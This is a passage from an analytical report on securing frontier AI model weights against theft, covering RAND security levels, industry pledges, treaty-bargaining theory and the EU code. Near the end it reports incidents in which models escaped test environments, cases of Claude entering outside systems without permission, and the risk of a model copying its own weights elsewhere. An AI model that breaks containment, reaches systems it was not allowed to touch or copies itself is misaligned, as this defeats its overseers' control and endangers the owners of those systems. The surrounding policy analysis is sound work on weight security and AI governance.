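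On cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It recommends security level 2+ anyway, because after a theft defenders could use AI to protect their systems and society could adapt. Google judges that the benefit of stronger security probably doesn't justify slowing innovation. This argument depends on how quickly defenders can adapt. A thief can use a stolen model the same day, whereas hospitals and power companies may take months to install a fix. Nevo argued that defenders generally adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to test and approve changes across many systems. Google's argument would be stronger with an estimate of how long adaptation takes and how much damage an attacker could do in the meantime.

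Nevo had criticised an earlier version of the framework for recommending SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, because SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The change to 2+ addresses much of that criticism but doesn't cover the attackers RAND worried about most. RAND argued that labs have to consider high-priority state operations because frontier models may come to matter for national security. It also gave reasons to think that experts underestimate states: most of their advanced operations never become public, and there are probably attacks nobody knows about yet.

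The sharpest disagreement is over automated AI research. Google recommends SL4 for a model that can replace its research teams, and warns that the consequences of a theft could be catastrophic. The SL5 Task Force describes roughly the same model, but gives a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a main reason to have SL5, one level higher. A state would probably make stealing such a model a top priority, and RAND designed SL4 for lower-priority operations. Google justifies going as high as SL4 but doesn't explain why it stops there. One possible reason is that a company may not want to recommend a level that nobody can yet reach while training a model.

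Google makes even SL4 conditional, stressing that the whole field must adopt it. Under its framework, Google can also accept less than the recommended level in some cases, including on the basis of a comparison with its rivals.

### What level have the labs reached?

The newest estimate dates from 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3.

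Earlier estimates, including Thiergart's of about SL2 in May 2025, are consistent with this. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum summary, put most labs at SL2 to SL3 and guessed that SL5 might take five years of research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from after April 2026, judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3. Together, these estimates suggest slow improvement since 2025, though the differences may only reflect the authors' differing judgments.

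The December reports are thin evidence because they rest on two unnamed people's accounts of unpublished reviews and cover only two companies, which may well be among the better protected. A level bundles dozens of measures, and a lab can have SL4 guards at its data centre but SL2 checks on its suppliers. RAND warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so such a lab should be rated SL2, but a friendly reviewer might settle on something in between. RAND's own experts disagreed about whether the SL3 measures should be slightly stricter or looser, and the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is probably smaller than that disagreement.

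Companies' own labels are little help in judging which RAND security level they have reached. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company had put its ASL-3 standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own safety policy and covers protection against misuse as well as theft of the weights, so the announcement doesn't mean that Anthropic had reached RAND's SL3, despite the shared number.

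*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. A lab can therefore lose control of access without any sophisticated hacking. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, and the incident is little evidence of how well Anthropic guards them. But it shows why RAND counts contractors and suppliers among the routes a thief might take.

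These estimates have faults, but none of them puts a lab at SL4. If the labs were much better protected than they suggest, people close to the labs would have had to underestimate their security every time.

### The pledge beside the levels

RAND's levels also help show how much the 2023 pledge required. Each row of the table covers one clause of the pledge. The second column gives the lowest level whose measures would let a company claim, without sounding absurd, that it had kept that clause. These placements are judgements, because the pledge predates the levels and doesn't mention them. The other columns show what RAND adds on the same subject.

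| Clause of the 2023 pledge | Lowest level that could satisfy it | SL3 adds | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property | SL1: sensitive data stay inside the company, with access controls and best-effort encryption | Central storage and dedicated devices for the weights | Preventing leaks comes before other company goals; vetting of investors | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret government intelligence |
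| Limit access to staff whose jobs require it | SL1: the principle of least privilege | Use of the weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions | Specialised hardware for every external interface; no personal devices nearby | Supervision of everyone who has access; no back-up route to lost keys |
| Run a robust programme to detect insider threats | SL3: the first level with such a programme | The programme itself; attack exercises that include insiders | An advanced programme; occasional integrity tests of employees | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
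| Store and use weights in an appropriately secure environment | SL1: a commercial cloud provider's data centre; SL2 if laptops don't count as secure | Guarded or locked data centres at all times; two independent layers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four layers | A completely isolated network; formal checks of key hardware; eight layers |

A company that takes the insider clause seriously needs only one item from SL3, an insider programme, because RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 has to meet. It could add that programme to an otherwise SL1 system, with no copy-resistant interfaces and no second layer of defence, and still claim to have kept every clause. A company that counts its access logs as a detection programme could make the same claim with even less.

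Each signatory to the pledge decides for itself which attackers to plan for. A defender of the pledge could reasonably read "appropriately secure" as requiring more security as the danger rises, so that once a state wants a model, only SL4 or SL5 is appropriate and a lab that stops at SL1 has broken its word. But a company can acknowledge that states are interested in a model and still recommend 2+, as Google does in its framework.

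If the December estimates are roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic already do more than the pledge's wording requires. They are still about one level short of stopping an ordinary state operation, and about two levels short of stopping one that a leading state treats as a top priority.

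## Why does agreement by consent stop at the least willing party?

A company could keep most of the 2023 pledge with SL1 security, far below what RAND considers necessary to defend against a state. People who study treaties have a standard explanation for such weak terms, which the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Where parties can act together only by agreement, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

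### Underdal's law

Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), identified three assumptions behind the law. A decision needs the consent of everyone it applies to. Each party decides by comparing the consequences it expects. And each cares only about its own gains and losses, so it doesn't mind if a rival gains more.

The assumption about rivals fits AI labs badly. A lab with strong security may support a strict agreement because it gains an advantage if only its competitors have to spend money to comply. A lab with weak security may refuse a requirement it could afford, because the delay from meeting it would let a competitor get ahead. Rivalry can therefore make the least willing lab even less willing to agree.

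Underdal also assumed that the parties consider a measure "only on its own merits", so nobody offers anything in return for a signature. He accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement can't do without, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz gave the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which came into force even though the United States had rejected it. Microsoft and Amazon were not pivotal to the 2026 Accord.

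### Five labs and one requirement

A small model makes the argument easier to check. Let pᵢ be the security that lab i provides now, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let aᵢ be the highest requirement that lab would accept if all the others met it too. Every lab will sign a requirement f only if f is no higher than any lab's limit, so the highest floor they can agree on is

f = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

After signing, each lab provides whichever is larger, pᵢ or f. The numbers below are invented.

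| Lab | Security now (p) | Highest requirement it would accept (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 30 | 35 |
| Lab 2 | 35 | 50 |
| Lab 3 | 40 | 60 |
| Lab 4 | 50 | 70 |
| Lab 5 | 55 | 80 |

The floor is 35 because all five labs would sign a requirement of 35, but Lab 1 would refuse 36. Only Lab 1 has to improve, by five points. Lab 2 already works at 35, and the other three labs work above it.

The other four limits have no effect on the floor. Lab 5 could raise its limit from 80 to 100, or lower it to 40, and the floor would stay at 35. A company's support for strict rules, even if sincere, is therefore a poor guide to the text it will sign.

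The agreement still requires at least one lab to improve whenever the smallest limit is above the lowest current level, as it is here (35 against 30). It would require every lab to improve only if the smallest limit were above the highest current level, so Lab 1 would have to accept more than 55. If Lab 1's lawyers let it sign nothing above 28, all five labs could truthfully say they were keeping the agreement without changing anything.

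Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measured the depth of a treaty by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, the floor of 35 has a depth of five for Lab 1 and zero for everyone else. If Lab 1 was going to reach 35 within the year anyway, the depth is zero for Lab 1 too. The paper compares treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier pieces. Full compliance with a floor of 35 would likewise be little evidence that the agreement had improved security.

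Security does not always fit on a single scale. Hovi and Sprinz noted that it can be hard to say which of two programmes is more ambitious, for instance when one covers more issues and the other has stricter rules. One lab might accept expensive hardware controls but refuse to vet its staff, while another has the opposite preference. If they consider each measure separately, each lab vetoes one and the agreement contains neither. They might both have signed an agreement with both measures, each accepting the one it disliked to get the one it wanted.

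### Drafting, voting and leaving

Thirty-five is the most that the five labs can agree on, but they may agree on less. Suppose Lab 1 prefers a text that requires 32 but would accept 35 over no agreement, while the others prefer 35 but would accept 32 over no agreement. They vote on one draft and turn to the other only if the first fails. If the draft with 35 comes first, Lab 1 can veto it, knowing that the others will then accept 32. If the draft with 32 comes first, the others can do the same to get 35.

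Hovi and Sprinz used an example like this to show that the least ambitious proposal doesn't always win, even when everyone has a veto. This is compatible with the model because both drafts are within Lab 1's limit, and the order of voting affects only how close the labs get to that limit. The example assumes that nobody can credibly threaten to walk out. If Lab 1 writes the only draft and the others believe it will leave over any change, the floor is 32.

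Their other objections concern what happens when the parties fail to agree. Underdal had in mind parties negotiating a new agreement, who each do as they like if the talks fail. But once a rule exists and only a unanimous vote can remove it, the party that likes the rule most can keep it in place. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but once they were in place, any one of them could block their removal. In the same way, Lab 5 could prevent Lab 1 from weakening an existing floor. Hovi and Sprinz noted that this effect depends on members being unable to leave, and a lab can usually abandon a voluntary promise.

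Majority voting would remove the veto, but Hovi and Sprinz's figures on environmental agreements suggest that parties often avoid outvoting each other even when the rules allow it. The rules required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, while in practice the parties decided that way in 79%. Competing companies would also have to consent to majority voting, and Lab 1 has an obvious reason to refuse, because it would lose its veto.

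### Wording that everyone can sign

Labs that can't agree on a number can leave it out. Suppose the text requires "appropriate" security, which a reasonable reader could take to mean anything from 25 to 80. Lab 1, at 30, and Lab 5, at 55, each decide that their current security is appropriate. All five labs sign, and none changes anything. A definite requirement of 35 would at least have made Lab 1 improve by five points.

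Lab 1 benefits from the loose version. The other labs might accept it because it sounds more demanding than 35, or because they hope to tighten it later. The organiser may simply want five signatures in time for an announcement. A loose text carries some risk for Lab 1, since a court or regulator could decide that "appropriate" means 60, but that risk is small if nobody has the job of interpreting the text.

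International agreements offer some evidence that drafters get signatures by weakening the terms. Downs and colleagues wrote that members of the Mediterranean Plan, a marine pollution agreement, reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping. The economist Scott Barrett raised a similar suspicion about the Paris climate agreement in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* (2015), asking whether 195 states could agree only because the text required very little of them.

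*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) covers more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not reduce participation. This suggests that drafters might win back signatures by loosening the obligations, but would gain little by giving up inspections. However, the countries may have tolerated inspection because they had promised so little, and inspectors can't do much with a vague obligation. It is also unclear how far a pattern among states applies to a handful of competing companies.

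The 2023 pledge may say "appropriately secure" because the least willing party would not accept stricter wording, because the drafters had no accepted standard to cite, or both. Once good standards exist, drafters who had only lacked a standard would start using one, while a reluctant signatory would keep asking for the loose phrase.

### The least willing signatory and the least protected holder

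A shared security minimum is only as strict as the least willing signatory will accept. This limit is easy to confuse with another, because a single company also determines how easily a state can steal a frontier model. That company is the least protected holder, since a thief needs only one copy.

Economists call the thief's side of this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defined it as one where everyone's protection equals the smallest amount anyone provides. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gave the example of a city wall, which defends only as well as its lowest point. Hirshleifer wrote that each individual then "has a veto on the total", which sounds like Underdal's law. But a lab can use this veto without attending a negotiation, just by neglecting its own security, and the other labs may not know.

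Varian modelled what happens when each party chooses its own effort. Party i gains vᵢ if the system holds, and each unit of effort costs it cᵢ. P(x) is the chance that the system holds when x is the lowest effort anyone makes. Varian left P general. This example uses P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ and two labs, X and Y, that each value avoiding a theft at 10. A unit of effort costs 1 for X and 4 for Y.

A lab deciding alone stops when another unit would cost more than it adds. With this function, that happens when the chance of safety reaches 1 − c/v. X would like a 90% chance, but Y stops at 60%. X gains nothing by doing more than Y, so it stops there too. The best level for the two labs combined is 1 − (1 + 4)/(10 + 10), or 75%. 60% is therefore too low for the pair, but Y has no reason of its own to go further.

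Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described the same result for two people. Each matches the other's contribution up to the most he would ever contribute, so they settle at the lower of the two maximums. Varian pointed out that they could also get stuck below that level, because neither gains from contributing more than the other does. An agreement can therefore help even if it requires no more than the less willing party's maximum, because it assures each side that the other will contribute.

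Adding parties makes the problem worse if their costs differ. Varian showed that when all parties value success equally, the ideal effort depends on their average cost, but the effort they actually make depends on the highest cost among them. Each new party may have the highest cost. If all the parties are identical, they choose the ideal effort without any help.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link situations because a person who slacks off in one lowers his own protection, so he gains less by leaving the work to others than he would if only the total mattered. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the theory.

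That optimism doesn't apply well to AI labs, because much of the harm from a stolen model falls on outsiders. In a pure weakest-link game, Labs 2 to 5 would also cut their security to 30, since anything more would be wasted. Companies have a reason not to, because each is also protecting its own secrets. The weakest-link model therefore describes the public's exposure better than it describes the labs' motives.

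Even the public's exposure depends on more than the weakest lab. Cornes (2007) examined "weaker-link" cases, which lie between the pure weakest-link case and a simple sum, so extra effort by a stronger party still helps. Protecting model weights is probably such a case, because a spy may not know which lab has the worst security, or may want the best model rather than one a year behind it.

If all five labs sign a requirement of 35 and meet it, the least willing signatory's limit and the least protected holder's security are both 35. They match because every company with comparable weights has signed, the requirement is definite, and nobody cheats. If a sixth company with a comparable model doesn't sign and keeps its security at 20, the floor is still 35, but a thief only has to overcome security of 20. If that company publishes its weights, a thief can download them, and the floor protects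 very little.

The floor can match the security level of the easiest targets even when different companies determine the two numbers. If Lab 1 would accept 60 but Lab 5 only 35, the floor is still 35, and the easiest targets are Labs 1 and 2, whose security is at 35. Raising the floor would then require persuading Lab 5, but somebody could make theft harder without any agreement by lending engineers to Labs 1 and 2 to improve their security.

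### Leaving out the reluctant lab

So far the model has had a fixed list of members. If the others go ahead without Lab 1, the smallest remaining limit is Lab 2's, so the floor rises to 50. Lab 1 stays outside at 30. The table compares this with the other possibilities, including one in which somebody compensates Lab 1 for accepting 50.

| Arrangement | Floor | Labs that must improve | Average security of all five | Least protected holder |
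|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | None | None | 42 | 30 |
| All five sign loose wording | None in effect | None | 42 | 30 |
| All five sign a definite requirement | 35 | Lab 1 | 43 | 35 |
| Lab 1 stays out | 50, for four labs | Labs 2 and 3 | 47 | 30 |
| Lab 1 signs after compensation | 50 | Labs 1, 2 and 3 | 51 | 50 |

Average security is much higher under the agreement without Lab 1 than under the one all five labs sign without payment. But a thief who can identify the weakest lab would prefer the agreement without Lab 1, because Lab 1's security is then 30 instead of 35. Which agreement is better depends on how well thieves can choose their target and on whether Lab 1's model is as good as the others.

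The floor of 50 may also be too optimistic an estimate. Each lab's limit is what it would accept if all the others met the requirement, and Lab 1 doesn't. Lab 2 might refuse to gain 15 points while a competitor carried on as before. If Lab 2 then left, Labs 3 to 5 could in principle agree on 60, but they would have two competitors that didn't have to meet the requirement.

Treaty researchers have argued for decades about whether to prefer many members or strict terms. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, concluded that overcoming Underdal's law requires limiting membership to the few most important countries. Downs and colleagues considered restricting membership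 to states that would rarely be tempted to cheat, so that the members could set and enforce higher standards. They said they did not know whether the trade-off between breadth and depth was real.

Barrett also argued, in *Consensus Treaties* (2002), that countries will often do better with a treaty that takes effect only if everyone joins, even if that treaty requires less of them. His result depends on a somewhat weaker form of rationality than economists usually assume. For model weights, the weakest-link problem is another reason to include everyone.

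A shallow first agreement might also be easier to deepen later. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states face the trade-off in their first trade agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Whether labs' preferences would converge in the same way is unknown. A lab that had met a requirement of 35 might find 45 less alarming, or might decide it had done enough.

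### Different requirements for different labs

The model also assumes that every lab must meet the same requirement. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that this assumption produces the trade-off. If two countries are willing to cut pollution sharply and a third is not, he reasoned, adding the third need not make the first two pollute more, because they can keep their strict limits and give the newcomer a looser one.

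In Gilligan's numerical example, without a treaty, four countries would each emit one unit of pollution and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five, with a separate limit for each, lowers the total to about 2.2. The fifth country is still allowed to emit about 1.3 units, far more than any of the others. If the first four make a treaty without it, the total is about 3.5. The fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without accepting a limit. It signs only because, in the model, one refusal blocks the whole treaty and sends everyone back to bargaining.

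Setting separate requirements of 35, 50, 60, 70 and 80 for the five labs would raise average security from 42 to 59, again assuming that each lab would accept its own limit while others did less. But the least protected holder would still be at 35, the same as with a single requirement. Strong security at Lab 5 doesn't make up for weak security at Lab 1 if both hold comparable weights, whereas a large pollution cut by one country makes up for a small cut by another because pollution adds up.

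Separate requirements make more sense when the labs' models differ. If Lab 1's model is two years behind and no state wants to steal it, a requirement of 35 may be enough. The labs could write one rule that ties required security to a model's capability, so that Lab 1 would face the stricter level only when its model caught up. Lab 1 might sign such a rule more readily than a flat requirement of 50, especially if it doubted it would catch up soon.

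In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier described the choice between a single agreement and separate ones as a choice between two kinds of waste. A single agreement offers the same terms to parties with very different costs, while tailored agreements multiply the work of negotiating. Five labs would need ten separate agreements to cover every pair, but a government that dealt with each lab individually would need only five, which seems manageable.

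### Payments and penalties

Paying Lab 1 to accept 50 gives the best result in the table, and in principle everyone can gain from such a deal. In the example with labs X and Y, moving from a 60% to a 75% chance of safety leaves Y worse off by about 0.4 and X better off by about 1.0. If X paid Y 0.7, both would come out ahead. X could also compensate Y with staff, equipment or a concession on another issue.

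Each further increase in the floor costs more per point, because more labs have reached their limits and must be compensated. If every point above a lab's limit requires the same compensation, raising the floor from 35 to 50 means paying for 15 points, all at Lab 1. Raising it from 50 to 60 means paying for another 20, because Lab 2 must also be paid, and going from 60 to 70 adds 30 more, because a third lab must be paid too. The labs also have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance once they know somebody is paying for it.

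Compensation can go to the most reluctant party's allies instead of to that party. Hovi and Sprinz described how EU governments negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants in the 1980s, when Britain was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually made concessions even though it still had a veto. A lab that refuses alone may similarly find its veto uncomfortable to use, but only if the public or the government can see which lab is refusing.

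Penalties can also move a reluctant lab if they are designed well. Varian found that simply making parties pay for the losses they cause doesn't generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule can, by having a court set a standard of care and making any party that falls short pay the others' losses if the system fails. If the standard in the two-lab example were the effort that gives a 75% chance of safety, Y would choose to meet it. But Y is worse off at 75% than at 60%, so without compensation it would not agree to the rule, and someone would have to impose it.

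States often enforce treaties by retaliating in kind, and Downs and colleagues showed that treaties that demand more need harsher retaliation. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side threatens two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. Labs are in a worse position. To retaliate in kind against a lab that neglected its security, the others would have to neglect their own, which would hurt them and the public and might not trouble the offender much.

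A penalty from outside the group avoids this problem. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, since a country can otherwise escape the penalties by not joining. He considered using trade restrictions but warned that powerful restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A government that threatened to stop buying from Lab 1 would have the same difficulty if its own agencies depended on Lab 1's models.

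## Do later AI agreements show the same pattern?

Three agreements since 2023 could have set a minimum for weight security. The companies faced very different amounts of pressure in each, so the three are a useful test of Underdal's law. In Seoul, each company wrote its own policy. The EU code was backed by a law. The White House Accord came from a president who wanted the industry to police itself. If the need for consent keeps security requirements weak, the EU code should be the strictest of the three.

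### Seoul left the level to each company

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, each company agreed to publish a policy that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains how the company will keep its models below them. The text lists robust security controls for unreleased weights as an example of what a policy could include. It also repeats the 2023 pledge's heading about investing in safeguards against cyberattacks and insiders, but doesn't specify which attackers those safeguards should stop.

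The companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies published by December 2025. By then the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty, and twelve of them had published a policy. Eleven of the twelve policies cover weight security. The table groups the policies by the passages METR quotes, so a full policy may contain more than the table shows.

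| What the policy promises about weight theft | Companies |
|---|---|
| Protection that should eventually hold against state attackers | G42, Google, Magic |
| Protection against particular groups, but not against targeted state operations | Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI |
| A list of security practices, with no class of attacker | Amazon, Cohere, OpenAI |
| Restricted access and protection in general terms | Meta, Nvidia |
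| Nothing | Naver |

G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, makes the boldest promise. Even at the second of its four levels, it wants model weights secure enough that a state-sponsored group would be "highly unlikely" to get them. On RAND's scale that means at least SL4, which is higher than either OpenAI or Anthropic is rated in the December 2026 estimates. But G42's levels apply only once a model reaches certain capabilities, so a company without such a model can make the promise without having to meet it yet.

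Anthropic gave a more careful list of the attackers it plans for, from hacktivists to corporate spies, and included state programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Microsoft's policy for high-risk models aims to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". xAI went further than either in one way, by claiming it already had enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor".

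Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The last two words allow Meta to stop when it decides that security has become too expensive.

The Seoul commitments did get companies to publish safety policies, a specific task with a deadline that most signatories completed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, and nine others followed, several within days of the deadline, which was the Paris summit. Eight had not published one by the end of 2025, and they remained signatories.

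No company had to change its weight security to sign. No major developer is known to have publicly refused, and a company could sign without promising anything about weights, as Naver did. In the five-lab model, this is like letting each lab set its own number or give none.

### How SL3 got into the EU code and out again

The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, whether or not they sign the EU code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce the Act's duties on these companies from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. Companies also have a reason to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the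 law, although under the code's own wording adherence isn't conclusive evidence. A reluctant lab will therefore probably accept more than it would in Seoul.

The EU's AI Office also chose independent experts, rather than the companies, to draft the text. The experts consulted widely. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker counted more than ten workshops with model providers and said that all the Western frontier developers had taken part, along with outside groups such as METR and RAND.

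The *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a common level of security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", enough to stop insiders and highly motivated, well-resourced non-state groups. If a company expected states to try to steal its weights, the draft only encouraged it to aim for SL4 or above. The drafters said that people had asked for more concrete measures and that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

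The third draft, from March 2025, seems to have kept SL3. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy based mainly on that draft, includes a commitment to meet "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The final text, published on 10 July, dropped this common level. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) instead asks each company to define its own "Security Goal" by naming the attackers it intends to stop. It mentions the RAND study only as an example of guidance that a company can compare itself with when it reports to the AI Office.

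| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders (SL3) | Those the company names, which must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects |
| State attackers | Encouragement to aim for SL4 or above if the company expects them | Part of the company's goal if it expects them |
| What to protect | Weights and related secrets, such as unpublished algorithms | Models and their physical infrastructure |
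| Storage of weights | Dedicated devices | A register of devices, but no need for dedicated ones |
| Confidential computing | Once "available and practical" | "As appropriate" |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
| Integrity tests of staff | None | Periodic |
| Freedom to depart from the list | None stated | A company may substitute a measure that meets the same objective |

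The final text is still much more detailed than the 2023 pledge. Its security appendix has 25 objectives, each with at least one measure. A company has to encrypt stored weights, check at least every six months who can access them, and run background checks on anyone who might get access. RAND places two of the listed measures, confidential computing and integrity tests, as high as SL4. But the appendix leaves out some of what RAND recommends for SL3, such as two independent layers of defence, so a company that did only what the appendix lists would fall short of SL3.

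A company that replaces a listed measure must justify the substitute to the AI Office, and it must also report its Security Goal there. The 2023 pledge required nothing similar. This reporting lets the AI Office see a weak goal and object to it, although the code sets no common level to measure the goal against.

The final text is stricter than the draft in one respect. A company that expects state attacks must include them in its security goal and take measures that meet the goal, whereas the draft only encouraged this. This gives the company a good reason to say it doesn't expect them, because naming a leading intelligence service as a likely thief commits it to something like SL4, which no lab is known to have reached.

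The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, but it also means one developer's decision to publish can end another developer's duty to protect its weights.

### Who objected, who signed and who changed

At least one objection to the drafts concerned weight security. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the measures for protecting stored weights "overly prescriptive" and asked for ones based on risk and outcomes. It didn't mention SL3. SL3 fits that request rather well, because it sets an outcome, namely which attackers a company has to stop, and lets the company choose how. The final text gives companies flexibility over the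 measures, as the paper wanted, but drops the common outcome.

Other industry complaints were about different things. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations, in an open letter, called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, mainly because of its reporting duties. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final version as simpler and closer to the wording of the law, but still complained that its duties to carry out checks were extensive and vaguely worded.

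By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers weights. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

Meta's refusal to sign is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, in which the least willing developer sets the level of the text, because the text went ahead without Meta. If the drafters gave up SL3 to win Meta's signature, they didn't get it. They may have done it for another company that would sign a loose text but not a strict one. Mistral, for example, had far less money than Google to spend on security. But there is no public record of any signatory saying it would refuse to sign over SL3.

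Weight security was probably not Meta's main concern either. The code's duty to protect a model ends when its developer publishes the weights, and Meta had published the weights of its leading models for years. Meta's own policy limited access to high-risk models to a core research team but did not specify any class of attacker, so the code would have required Meta at least to name some classes.

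AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would probably shift companies towards safer practices. For the security of model weights, the best sign of this may be a change at Google. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, Google recommends only security level 2 for three of the five capability thresholds, and that level doesn't cover insiders. The code requires every Security Goal to cover them, and in April 2026 Google raised those three recommendations to "2+", which does. The timing is consistent with the code having prompted the change, but Google had other reasons to make it, including Nevo's criticism, and a recommendation in a framework doesn't prove that Google's data centres meet it.

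### The 2026 Accord leaves out weight theft

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. According to Mascellino, the first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and what risks they pose in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

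The cybersecurity in the first layer concerns attacks by models, so companies should make sure their models don't hack or enter other people's systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which a model got out of its test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude entered outside systems without permission. Such controls might also stop a model from copying its own weights to another machine, a danger the EU code covers explicitly, but they would do little to stop a spy from copying the weights. "Cybersecurity" could be read broadly to include theft, but a company that ignored theft could still claim to have kept the Accord.

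On 3 December the six signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which Stan reported is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply, and the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

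Those standards are most naturally read as each company's own. The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could produce common ones, but they set no date for doing so. By the time they discuss a common text, all six will probably have internal standards, and each will have a reason to prefer a common standard that it already meets.

The task force had an obvious opportunity to bring up theft when it met under the head of US intelligence, a day before the Financial Times reported on the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Weight security could still appear in the timetables due at the end of the month, because "technical safety controls" is broad enough to include it. But as of early December, the Accord has not required anyone to change how they protect weights.

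Reports of the lunch and the December meeting don't explain why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. Both had signed the 2023 pledge, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so they don't seem to object to voluntary agreements in general. They may have disliked the outside audits or signing a text drafted by a rival, or the organisers may not have pressed them. Their absence would matter more if the Accord covered theft, because other labs train and run their models in Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres.

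Meta refused a code that outside experts had written but signed an accord that its chief executive had drafted. This fits the idea that whoever drafts an agreement has a lot of influence over how much it demands, but it is weak evidence because the two texts differ in so many other ways.

### Other explanations for weak wording

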